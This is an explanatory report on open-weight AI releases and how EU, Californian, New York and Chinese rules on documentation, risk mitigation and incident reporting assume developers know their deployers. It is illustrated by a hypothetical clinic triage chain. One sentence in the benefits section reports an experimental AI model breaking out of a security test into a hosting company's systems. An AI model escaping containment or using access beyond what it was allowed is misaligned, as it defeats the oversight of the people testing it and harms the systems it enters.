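# Open-weight AI models and developer duties that assume known deployers

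## Open-weight releases and the people who deploy them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss. Once the organisation that trained the model (the releaser) publishes the parameters, it has little control over who runs the model or for what purpose. Laws and voluntary codes place a growing number of duties on AI developers, including documenting models, disclosing known risks, watching for misuse and reporting serious incidents. Many of these duties assume that the developer has customers, user accounts and usage logs.

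Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI ran into the mismatch when they adapted a general risk framework to open-weight models. The resulting *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the general framework's protocols assume a developer who can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release. A developer that releases weights usually can't do any of these for a copy on someone else's computer, but it may still be able to achieve the purpose of some duties.

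### What a releaser publishes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data, which takes a great deal of computing for a large model. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files, freely available software and enough hardware can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights as the component that matters most for governance, because they define the model's behaviour and access to them lets users repurpose it.

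When a customer uses a model through a company's interface, the company runs the model on its own servers and returns the answer, so the customer never receives the weights. The company can refuse a request, filter the answer, or replace the model with a new version at any time. A downloaded model sends nothing back to the releaser. Its user can leave out any filter, keep an old version indefinitely, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Some developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to it. With their paying customers, they are in the same position as a closed developer, one that keeps its weights private.

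An "open-weight" release can include less than an "open-source" one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks open-source AI developers for detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's analysts checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that shipped this information. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The distinction matters less for duties that depend on knowing deployers, because publishing the data and code as well would help outsiders study a model but would not help the releaser learn who runs it.

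### Scale and benefits

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Western families include gpt-oss, Llama, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models. Over 170,000 models derive from Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's account of the platform's autumn report, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

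Open-weight models are downloaded in large numbers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million cumulative downloads for Qwen and 476 million for Llama by March 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released on 4 September, had about 410,000 downloads within days, according to the index maintained by Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

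None of these figures measures the number of deployers. Lambert and Brand's data count every request to the server that holds the model file as a download, so automated tests and bots inflate the total. But a company that copies a model to its own machines once and then serves a million people from them adds only one download. The data exclude downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lambert and Brand still think the counts track broad trends, and other usage data are consistent with the counts, but a releaser who sees "3 million" on its model's page cannot tell whether that means a few thousand organisations or several hundred thousand.

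How much these duties matter depends partly on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry an attack through many steps. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and a model almost seven months older on the networks. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence and draws no inference about other capabilities. It also warned that the estimate could not be used to predict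 whether open models would repeat the jump that closed ones made in spring 2026. In a later joint British and American test, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but still far behind the leading American models. Even so, a lag of months means that many abilities that prompt duties for closed developers soon appear in models whose deployers nobody has a record of.

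Open weights also have benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, send no data to anyone, adapt the model to its own task and keep using a version that no supplier can alter or retire. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that 44% of 2026 research papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Tse and colleagues add that open weights make it easier to serve languages and regions that commercial developers neglect, and that they spread the power to build and study AI beyond a few firms. Open weights can also help defend against cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese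 open-weight model after commercial American ones had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Part of the value of open weights comes from privacy, which also limits what releasers can know about how their models are used. A clinic that keeps patient data in the building keeps it from the releaser too, so a rule that gave releasers full information about every deployer would remove one of the main reasons to choose an open model.

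### From releaser to end user

Several parties can stand between a releaser and the person who reads the model's answer. One hypothetical case will serve throughout.

A releaser publishes the weights of a general-purpose chat model on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope, where others can download them. A hobbyist downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on medical questions and answers, and uploads the result under a new name. That makes the hobbyist a modifier and the new model a derivative. Someone the hobbyist doesn't know then compresses the derivative by storing each weight less precisely, which lets it run on cheaper hardware but makes it somewhat less accurate, and uploads that version too. An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, adds the compressed version to its catalogue. A start-up, the system builder,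 rents this access and builds a triage assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests how urgently they need care. A clinic buys the assistant and puts it to use, which makes the clinic the deployer. The clinic's patients and reception staff are the end users, and the releaser has met neither them nor anyone else in the chain.

(These names describe what each party does. Statutes draw their own lines between a provider and a deployer.)

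This case is not unusual. Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models, and three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in their data. Modifiers are not always hobbyists. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a 华尔街见闻 article summarizing Hugging Face's summer report. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the same year. Casper and colleagues point out that these stages often take place in different countries, and that a long chain makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

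A party can fairly easily trace a model back up the chain, at least one step at a time. The hobbyist knows whose model it was, and Hugging Face has a field in which an uploader can name the parent model. Finding out who uses the model further down the chain is much harder. The clinic has a contract with the start-up, and the start-up has an account with the inference provider, so these three can find each other. Before that, the model was passed on as a free download, with no contract and often without anyone giving a name. The knowledge that a duty requires may therefore be held by a company the releaser has never dealt with. If the start-up had put the compressed model on its own server, the inference provider would not be involved either, and only the start-up and the clinic would have any view of what patients type.

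### Four senses of knowing a deployer

"Knowing" a deployer can mean knowing who they are (identity), having a way to reach them (contact), seeing what they do with the model (observation), or being able to change or stop that use (control). These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone. Someone with a mailing list can contact subscribers without seeing how they use the model. An inference provider can read prompts from an account registered with a throwaway address, and can close the account, without learning who owns it.

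A closed developer usually has some of all four. Its customers open accounts and pay bills, its servers log what passes through them, and it can revoke a customer's access. Casper and colleagues write that central access lets a developer check customers' identities, monitor for misuse and enforce usage rules, and that open-weight models generally lack a central point of access.

| Sense | Closed developer | Releaser, after publication | Who has it in the triage case |
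|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account and payment details, sometimes identity checks | Names from sign-up forms or support contracts, and deployers who come forward | The start-up knows the clinic; the inference provider knows the start-up |
| Contact | A message to every account | Public notices, for those who look | The same two companies, each for its own customer |
| Observation | Logs of prompts and answers | Public derivatives, download counts and published reports | The inference provider sees prompts; the start-up sees how its assistant runs |
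| Control | Filters, usage limits, suspension, replacement of the model | Its own model page and any access it sells itself | The inference provider can stop serving the model; the start-up can switch to another |

The closed column somewhat overstates what closed developers know. Had the start-up built its assistant on a closed model, the developer would have known the start-up and could have cut it off, but it might never have heard of the clinic. It would have seen questions about chest pain without knowing whether a patient, a nurse or a novelist had typed them. Tse and colleagues concede that closed providers' view of actual downstream use "remains narrow". A fair test compares the releaser with a closed developer who has only this partial knowledge.

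Releasers still have limited means of identifying, contacting and observing deployers. Some ask people to identify themselves before they download, a practice called gating, but this covers few downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of heavily downloaded models, those that asked users both to accept conditions and to share information drew 1.2% of downloads in 2025. Gating also identifies only the person who downloaded the original model, who in the triage case is the hobbyist, five steps away from any patient. A releaser can post a notice on the model's page, but the inference provider may not see it. The releaser can also observe whatever deployers do in public. It has no control over existing copies, because it can delete its own page but cannot recall what others have already downloaded.

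### The argument and its possible outcomes

The worry about open weights and developer duties can now take the form of an argument.

1. A duty requires the developer to have some knowledge of deployers, in at least one of the four senses.
2. Publishing the weights removes that knowledge.
3. No substitute serves the duty's purpose, a substitute being a measure that works without the knowledge.
4. Therefore an open-weight releaser cannot meet the duty.

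The conclusion follows from the premises if "meeting" a duty means serving its purpose. But whether the premises hold can vary from duty to duty.

Premise 1 is entirely false for some duties. A record of the computing power used in training is the same whether one clinic or a million people run the model. Other duties require only one kind of knowledge. To warn the clinic of a fault, a developer needs a way to contact it but doesn't need to read its patients' messages.

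Premise 2 is true of a private copy on a private machine, but it is weaker for use that runs through large intermediaries. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to inference providers, had open weights. Those requests all went through companies that keep customer accounts, and a releaser could in principle ask these companies for help. Hosted use and downloads can diverge widely. Lambert and Brand found that one model by the Chinese company Xiaomi rose within weeks to 27% of the open-model traffic they tracked on OpenRouter without a matching rise in downloads. These OpenRouter figures don't measure how much use is private. Many of the repackagers whom Longpre and colleagues describe also prepare models to run on people's own computers, where no intermediary can see how they are used.

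Most of the disagreement is likely to be about premise 3. Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect ways to learn about misuse: watching for abuse of comparable closed models, examining derivatives on public sites, and sharing early warnings across the industry. They accept that these methods do not close the gap in visibility, and claim only that they can reveal classes of misuse. That may be enough for a duty whose purpose is to learn what kinds of misuse occur, but the methods don't help if the purpose is to stop a particular user.

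A releaser may meet a duty directly, as with the record of training compute, or through a substitute that serves the same purpose. Otherwise, it meets the duty in form only or not at all. Compliance in form only is easy to miss because the paperwork looks right. For example, a rule might tell developers to notify "known deployers" of a dangerous fault. The releaser in the triage case knows of no deployers, so it complies without notifying anyone, and the clinic goes on using the assistant.

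Whether a measure is a weak substitute or an empty formality is a matter of judgement, but a practical test is whether it would make any difference at the clinic. A public notice would if the inference provider read it and acted on it. The releaser would not need to know the clinic's name. Nor would a closed developer, which would have written to the start-up and relied on it to pass the warning on.

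## Developer duties in law and the exemptions for open releases

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for developers of general-purpose models and exempts some open releases from some of them. California and New York have passed narrower laws for developers of the largest models, with no exemption for open weights. China has published non-binding guidance that discusses open models directly. The European exemption is of limited help to releasers. It removes paperwork that a releaser could complete without knowing any deployers, but for the most capable models it leaves in place the duties to mitigate risks and report incidents, which are the difficult ones for a releaser.

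### Who counts as a provider

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many kinds of system. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute, so nearly every well-known open-weight chat model meets the test.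 The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market. The provider is the developer who uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. In the triage case, the releaser is therefore the provider of the chat model. The hobbyist almost certainly isn't a provider, because the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only when the modification used a large share of the original training compute. The start-up is the provider of an AI system, which is a separate role with its own duties.

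A releaser outside the EU can avoid the provider role if it first makes the model available abroad and clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU. Whoever later brings a system containing the model to the EU market then becomes the model's provider. If the releaser in the triage case had done this, a European start-up could have to document a training run it took no part in.

### The four duties in Article 53

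Article 53(1) sets four duties for providers. Point (a) requires technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules, can ask to see it. The Commission's summary for providers lists the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption among the contents. A releaser has all of this in its own records, and none of it depends on who later runs the model.

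Point (b) requires information for companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems, so that they understand its abilities and limits and can meet their own obligations. In the triage case that company is the start-up. The Commission expects providers to make this information available proactively. A releaser has no list of such companies, but the Act requires the provider to "make available" the information, and a public web page does that. So point (b) assumes at most a way to reach system builders, and publication is a reasonable substitute. (The EU's Code of Practice includes a form for both sets of documentation.)

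The other two duties concern training data. Point (c) requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Point (d) requires it to publish a summary of the content it trained on. A provider can do both before anyone downloads the model. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

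Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of qualifying open-source models from points (a) and (b) and from the duty to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal the data used to train it. Mozilla's findings on undisclosed training data support this reasoning.

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that their published weights, architecture and usage information already provide a good deal of transparency. Neither reason concerns how little a releaser knows about deployers, so it would be a mistake to read the exemption as the legislator's answer to that problem.

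An exempt releaser must also publish much of the information that point (b) requires. To qualify, it must make the usage information public, which the guidelines say should cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The difference may affect the start-up only later, because point (b) requires the provider to keep its information up to date, while the guidelines' conditions for the exemption don't mention updating. If the releaser discovers after six months that the model often gets children's doses wrong, the exemption does not require it to revise the page.

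### What makes a licence free and open-source

Having open weights is not enough for the exemption. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it fails if one of these rights is missing. The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users
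- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

The provider also must not charge for the model, and the Commission reads "charging" broadly. Offering the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use counts as monetisation. So does hosting the model only on the provider's own site and showing visitors paid advertisements. The provider may sell optional services, such as support or premium versions with extra features, as long as the free model remains fully usable without them.

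The guidelines are less clear about limits meant for safety. Under one paragraph, the licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution under the same or comparable terms. Four paragraphs later, the Commission allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The later paragraph is most naturally read as an exception to the earlier one.

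On that reading, a clause against designing biological weapons would probably be allowed. A broader acceptable use policy that also bans spam, explicit stories and unlicensed professional advice is harder to judge, because some of those uses don't pose the kind of significant risk the guidelines describe. A developer who releases a model under such a policy can't be certain that the exemption applies until a court or the Commission decides a case.

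### Whether keeping some control costs the exemption

These conditions seem to create a perverse incentive for releasers to give up all control to keep the exemption, since they may lose it if they restrict use to retain some control. How far this holds depends on the kind of knowledge or control the releaser wants.

The problem is most serious when the releaser needs to know who deployers are and how to contact them. A licence that requires companies above some number of users to ask for permission gives the releaser this information about the largest deployers. A separate commercial licence does the same for paying businesses. Both terms may have purely commercial motives, but they give the releaser a partial list of deployers, and both disqualify the licence.

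Asking people to identify themselves before download is less of a problem, because the Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable security measure if it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. However, if access to the model requires collecting personal data, the Commission treats this like monetisation unless the processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A releaser could presumably collect email addresses to warn people about a security flaw, but it could not use the same list to sell a hosted version. A warning that the model gives bad medical advice falls between these cases, because it concerns patients' safety more than the model's security.

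A licence can include most safety-based bans and still qualify for the open-release exemptions, but releasers can't learn from a ban whether anyone is breaking it. The rules therefore allow the restrictions that give releasers the least information about deployers, and penalise some of the terms that would give them more.

Losing the exemption adds a modest amount of work. A releaser without it has to write the two sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. A large company that publishes a model card and a technical report already has much of the material. The work is a greater burden for a university group or a small start-up, which might well choose a standard permissive licence to avoid it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so their releasers can restrict use without taking on further duties under Articles 53 and 54. The perverse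 incentive not to restrict use therefore affects mainly smaller developers and less dangerous models.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the Act creates a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

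A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, whose weights it published in July 2024. Open-weight models therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

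Once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions no longer apply and Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider can evaluate a model without knowing who will deploy it, although it helps to know how people will use it. Mitigating risks may require control over the model, depending on the measure. Reporting incidents requires someone to observe what happens after release, and the Act makes no allowance for a provider who can't.

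The number of releasers affected could grow. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or narrow the scope another way. If it does neither, duties designed for a few rich companies will apply to releasers with far smaller staffs.

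### What the Code of Practice says about public weights

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that doesn't sign it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. Under the Act, only adherence to harmonised standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the Code doesn't create one. But the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

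Commitment 6, on security, contains the Code's clearest concession to open weights. Signatories commit to protecting a model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its parameters for download or securely delete them. Protection against theft serves no purpose after publication, because anyone can download the parameters. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. A strong open release can therefore end the security duty for other companies' weaker models, including closed models.

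The Code sets no similar end point for safety mitigations, which Commitment 5 requires throughout the model's life. They must be robust to attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and suited to how the provider distributes the model. Some of the examples, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, work for open weights, but others, such as monitoring inputs and outputs, work only where the provider runs the model. The European Commission also lists withholding the weights at first and limiting access to vetted users, which a provider can do only before it publishes the weights.

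Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories should proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Suggested restrictions include changing the licence. Measure 10.1 calls for a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. A developer that knows of no such systems can honestly comply by writing almost nothing, which gives the AI Office little information about where the model ended up. Public weights make one part of Measure 3.5, on monitoring, easier to meet, because they count under the Code as a way of giving outside evaluators access.

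Because so many controls end at publication, the decision to publish matters most, and DeepSeek has begun to formalise it. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the policy summary that the company released on 3 December 2026. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are close to the four risks that the Code requires signatories to examine. At the lowest tier, L1, DeepSeek may publish a model's weights if it assesses the model's risk as lower than that of the strongest model in an open-weight reference class. A model that matches or exceeds that reference but remains below a set of frontier models is in L2 and has to meet extra conditions. At L3, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if it has documented a safety margin. None of these tests requires the company to know who will download the model.

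### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request measures such as mitigation or a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would be poorly suited to an open-weight model because it would not reach downloaded copies.

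Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so the start-up in the triage case may have gained at least sixteen months to prepare, while the releaser gained no extra time.

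### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties.

California's statute defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It doesn't mention open weights, but a download allows all of these things, so whoever publishes the weights deploys the model. The statute's terms give no role to a clinic that then uses it.

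Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments in the report. As in the EU's Code, the security part of the framework covers only unreleased weights. A developer that releases open weights can write all these documents without knowing who will deploy the model.

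A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that releases open weights may learn of an incident only from the news, or may never learn of it. If it never does, it has missed no deadline, and the state receives no report. Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they identify such incidents, and regulators can question those descriptions. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

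New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Its definition of "deploy" also includes making a model available to others to use, modify or copy. Neither law requires developers to notify deployers of a fault, unlike Colorado's 2024 AI act, which required notice to "known deployers".

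An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. The order itself did not displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that.

### China's framework

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't law, and the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it guidance in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but Wen adds that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That gives a Chinese releaser a practical reason to follow it.

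The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* as partly a response to the global spread of open models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names two weaknesses of open-source models: others can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for safety rules that the vendor sets alone and outsiders struggle to audit.

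Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends that open-source developers and their communities work more closely on risk disclosure, clearly defined prohibited uses and clearer security obligations. The interviewer in the 华侨网 piece says that Framework 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. This places some responsibility on the people who control the copies. A releaser can disclose risks and list prohibited uses without knowing who these people are, but it can't tell whether they comply.

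China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A company that only publishes weights arguably falls outside them, but one that also runs a public chatbot has to comply for the chatbot.

### Duties, assumptions and exemptions

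In the table, "open-source exemption" means the exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act. It requires a qualifying licence and does not cover models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Legal source | Knowledge of deployers assumed | Exemption for open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | AI Act, Art. 53(1)(a) | None | Open-source exemption |
| Information for system builders | AI Act, Art. 53(1)(b) | Contact, though publication can replace it | Open-source exemption |
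| Copyright policy | AI Act, Art. 53(1)(c) | None | None |
| Public summary of training content | AI Act, Art. 53(1)(d) | None | None |
| Authorised representative in the EU | AI Act, Art. 54 | None | Open-source exemption |
| Evaluation of models with systemic risk | AI Act, Art. 55(1)(a) | None, though knowledge of likely uses helps | None |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | AI Act, Art. 55(1)(b) | Some observation; control for measures that act after release | None |
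| Serious incident reporting | AI Act, Art. 55(1)(c) | Observation | None |
| Cybersecurity | AI Act, Art. 55(1)(d) | None | None in the Act; under the Code, the duty ends when the weights are public |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | None | None |
| Catastrophic-risk framework (large developers) | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Mostly none; observation to identify incidents | None; SB 53's security provisions cover only unreleased weights |
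| Incident reporting within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Observation | None |
| Risk disclosure and defined prohibited uses | TC260 recommendations (not binding) | None to publish them; observation to check compliance | None needed |

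## Documentation for readers the releaser never meets

Documentation looks like the easiest of these duties for an open-weight releaser to meet. The developer records how it made the model, what the model can do and where it falls short, and gives this record to the people who need it. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, those people are regulators who request it and companies that build the model into their own products. A releaser can reach those companies with a public web page.

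The first premise of the argument against open releases, that a duty requires knowledge of deployers, is false for documentation if documenting means publishing. But the duty is meant to help builders understand the model. To understand it, the start-up in the triage case has to find the document, and the document has to describe the model the start-up is running and include the facts that matter when software judges how urgently a patient needs care.

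### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a Model Documentation Form that developers can fill in. Each item has boxes showing whether it is intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream providers", the form's term for those who build on the model. National authorities have to request their items through the AI Office.

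| Subject | For authorities, on request | For downstream providers, proactively |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, release dates, parent models, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
| Model | Architecture, design choices, number of parameters | Architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, a range for the number of parameters |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of AI system | The same, plus how to integrate the model and the hardware and software it needs |
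| Training | Method, reasons for key decisions, computing power, energy | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, cleaning, amount, how the developer obtained it, checks for unsuitable content and bias | Types, sources and cleaning |

Some of these divisions are odd for a builder. The form reserves proof of authenticity for authorities, although a company that got its copy from a stranger has more use for it. This proof can be a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The form also has no field for test results, error rates or known failures, so a releaser that knew its model often underrated the seriousness of chest pain could complete every field meant for the start-up without mentioning it.

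Under the Code, signatories publish contact details so that downstream providers can ask such questions and request whatever else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The signatory has to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. It doesn't need to know about the start-up beforehand, because the start-up makes the first contact. However, answering questions takes more work as more people ask them, whereas a web page can serve more readers without extra work. Releasers covered by the open-source exemption don't have this duty to answer, so people building on their models depend on the published documentation.

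The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) has one documentation rule specifically for open releases. Signatories must ban copyright-infringing uses of a model in their acceptable use policy or terms, but if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they only have to alert users to the prohibition in the accompanying documentation. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, explains that these developers could not add a contractual ban to such a licence. A releaser can comply with a sentence or two, without knowing who will use the model. The notice will reach the start-up only if the documentation is passed on with the weights.

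### Whether readers can find it

The AI Act requires a public summary of training content even for open releases that are exempt from some of its other duties. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries with search engines and AI tools, then checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. By January 2026 they had found four, plus a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that had a similar structure but was not labelled as the official summary. They found none from Google, OpenAI, Meta or Mistral.

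Many more public summaries appeared as enforcement approached, but they were not much easier to find. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that they had found some pages almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. By early December the group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

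These summaries are mainly for copyright holders and others with rights in the data, so they are weak evidence of how well builders are served. But even people whose job was to find the documents struggled to do so, and a start-up with a product to ship will give up sooner. The European Commission anticipated this problem, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for the summary to appear with the model on every public distribution channel as well as on the provider's website. Hugging Face already does this with model cards, which are the main text of the pages that offer the weights. A builder who visits the page is unlikely to miss the card, though software can download the weights without anyone opening the page.

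### What model cards contain

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to describe a model's performance and limits. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. According to a summary by Blankvoort and colleagues, the study found that only 44.2% of models had a card, and that the cards seldom matched established guidelines in structure or content. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the site, reported that 67% had a card and that half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words.

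Most of these models have hardly any users, so popular models are a better guide to what a builder is likely to read. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card (99.6%), and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. Information security was the most common topic, appearing in the documentation of 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers (256) and harmful bias (183).

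The researchers also compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its card and found no meaningful association. R², the share of variation that a fitted curve explains, was below 0.01 for every type of curve they tried. The developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google tended to have many of the keywords and Qwen's had few. How much the start-up can read about its model therefore depends largely on which company made it.

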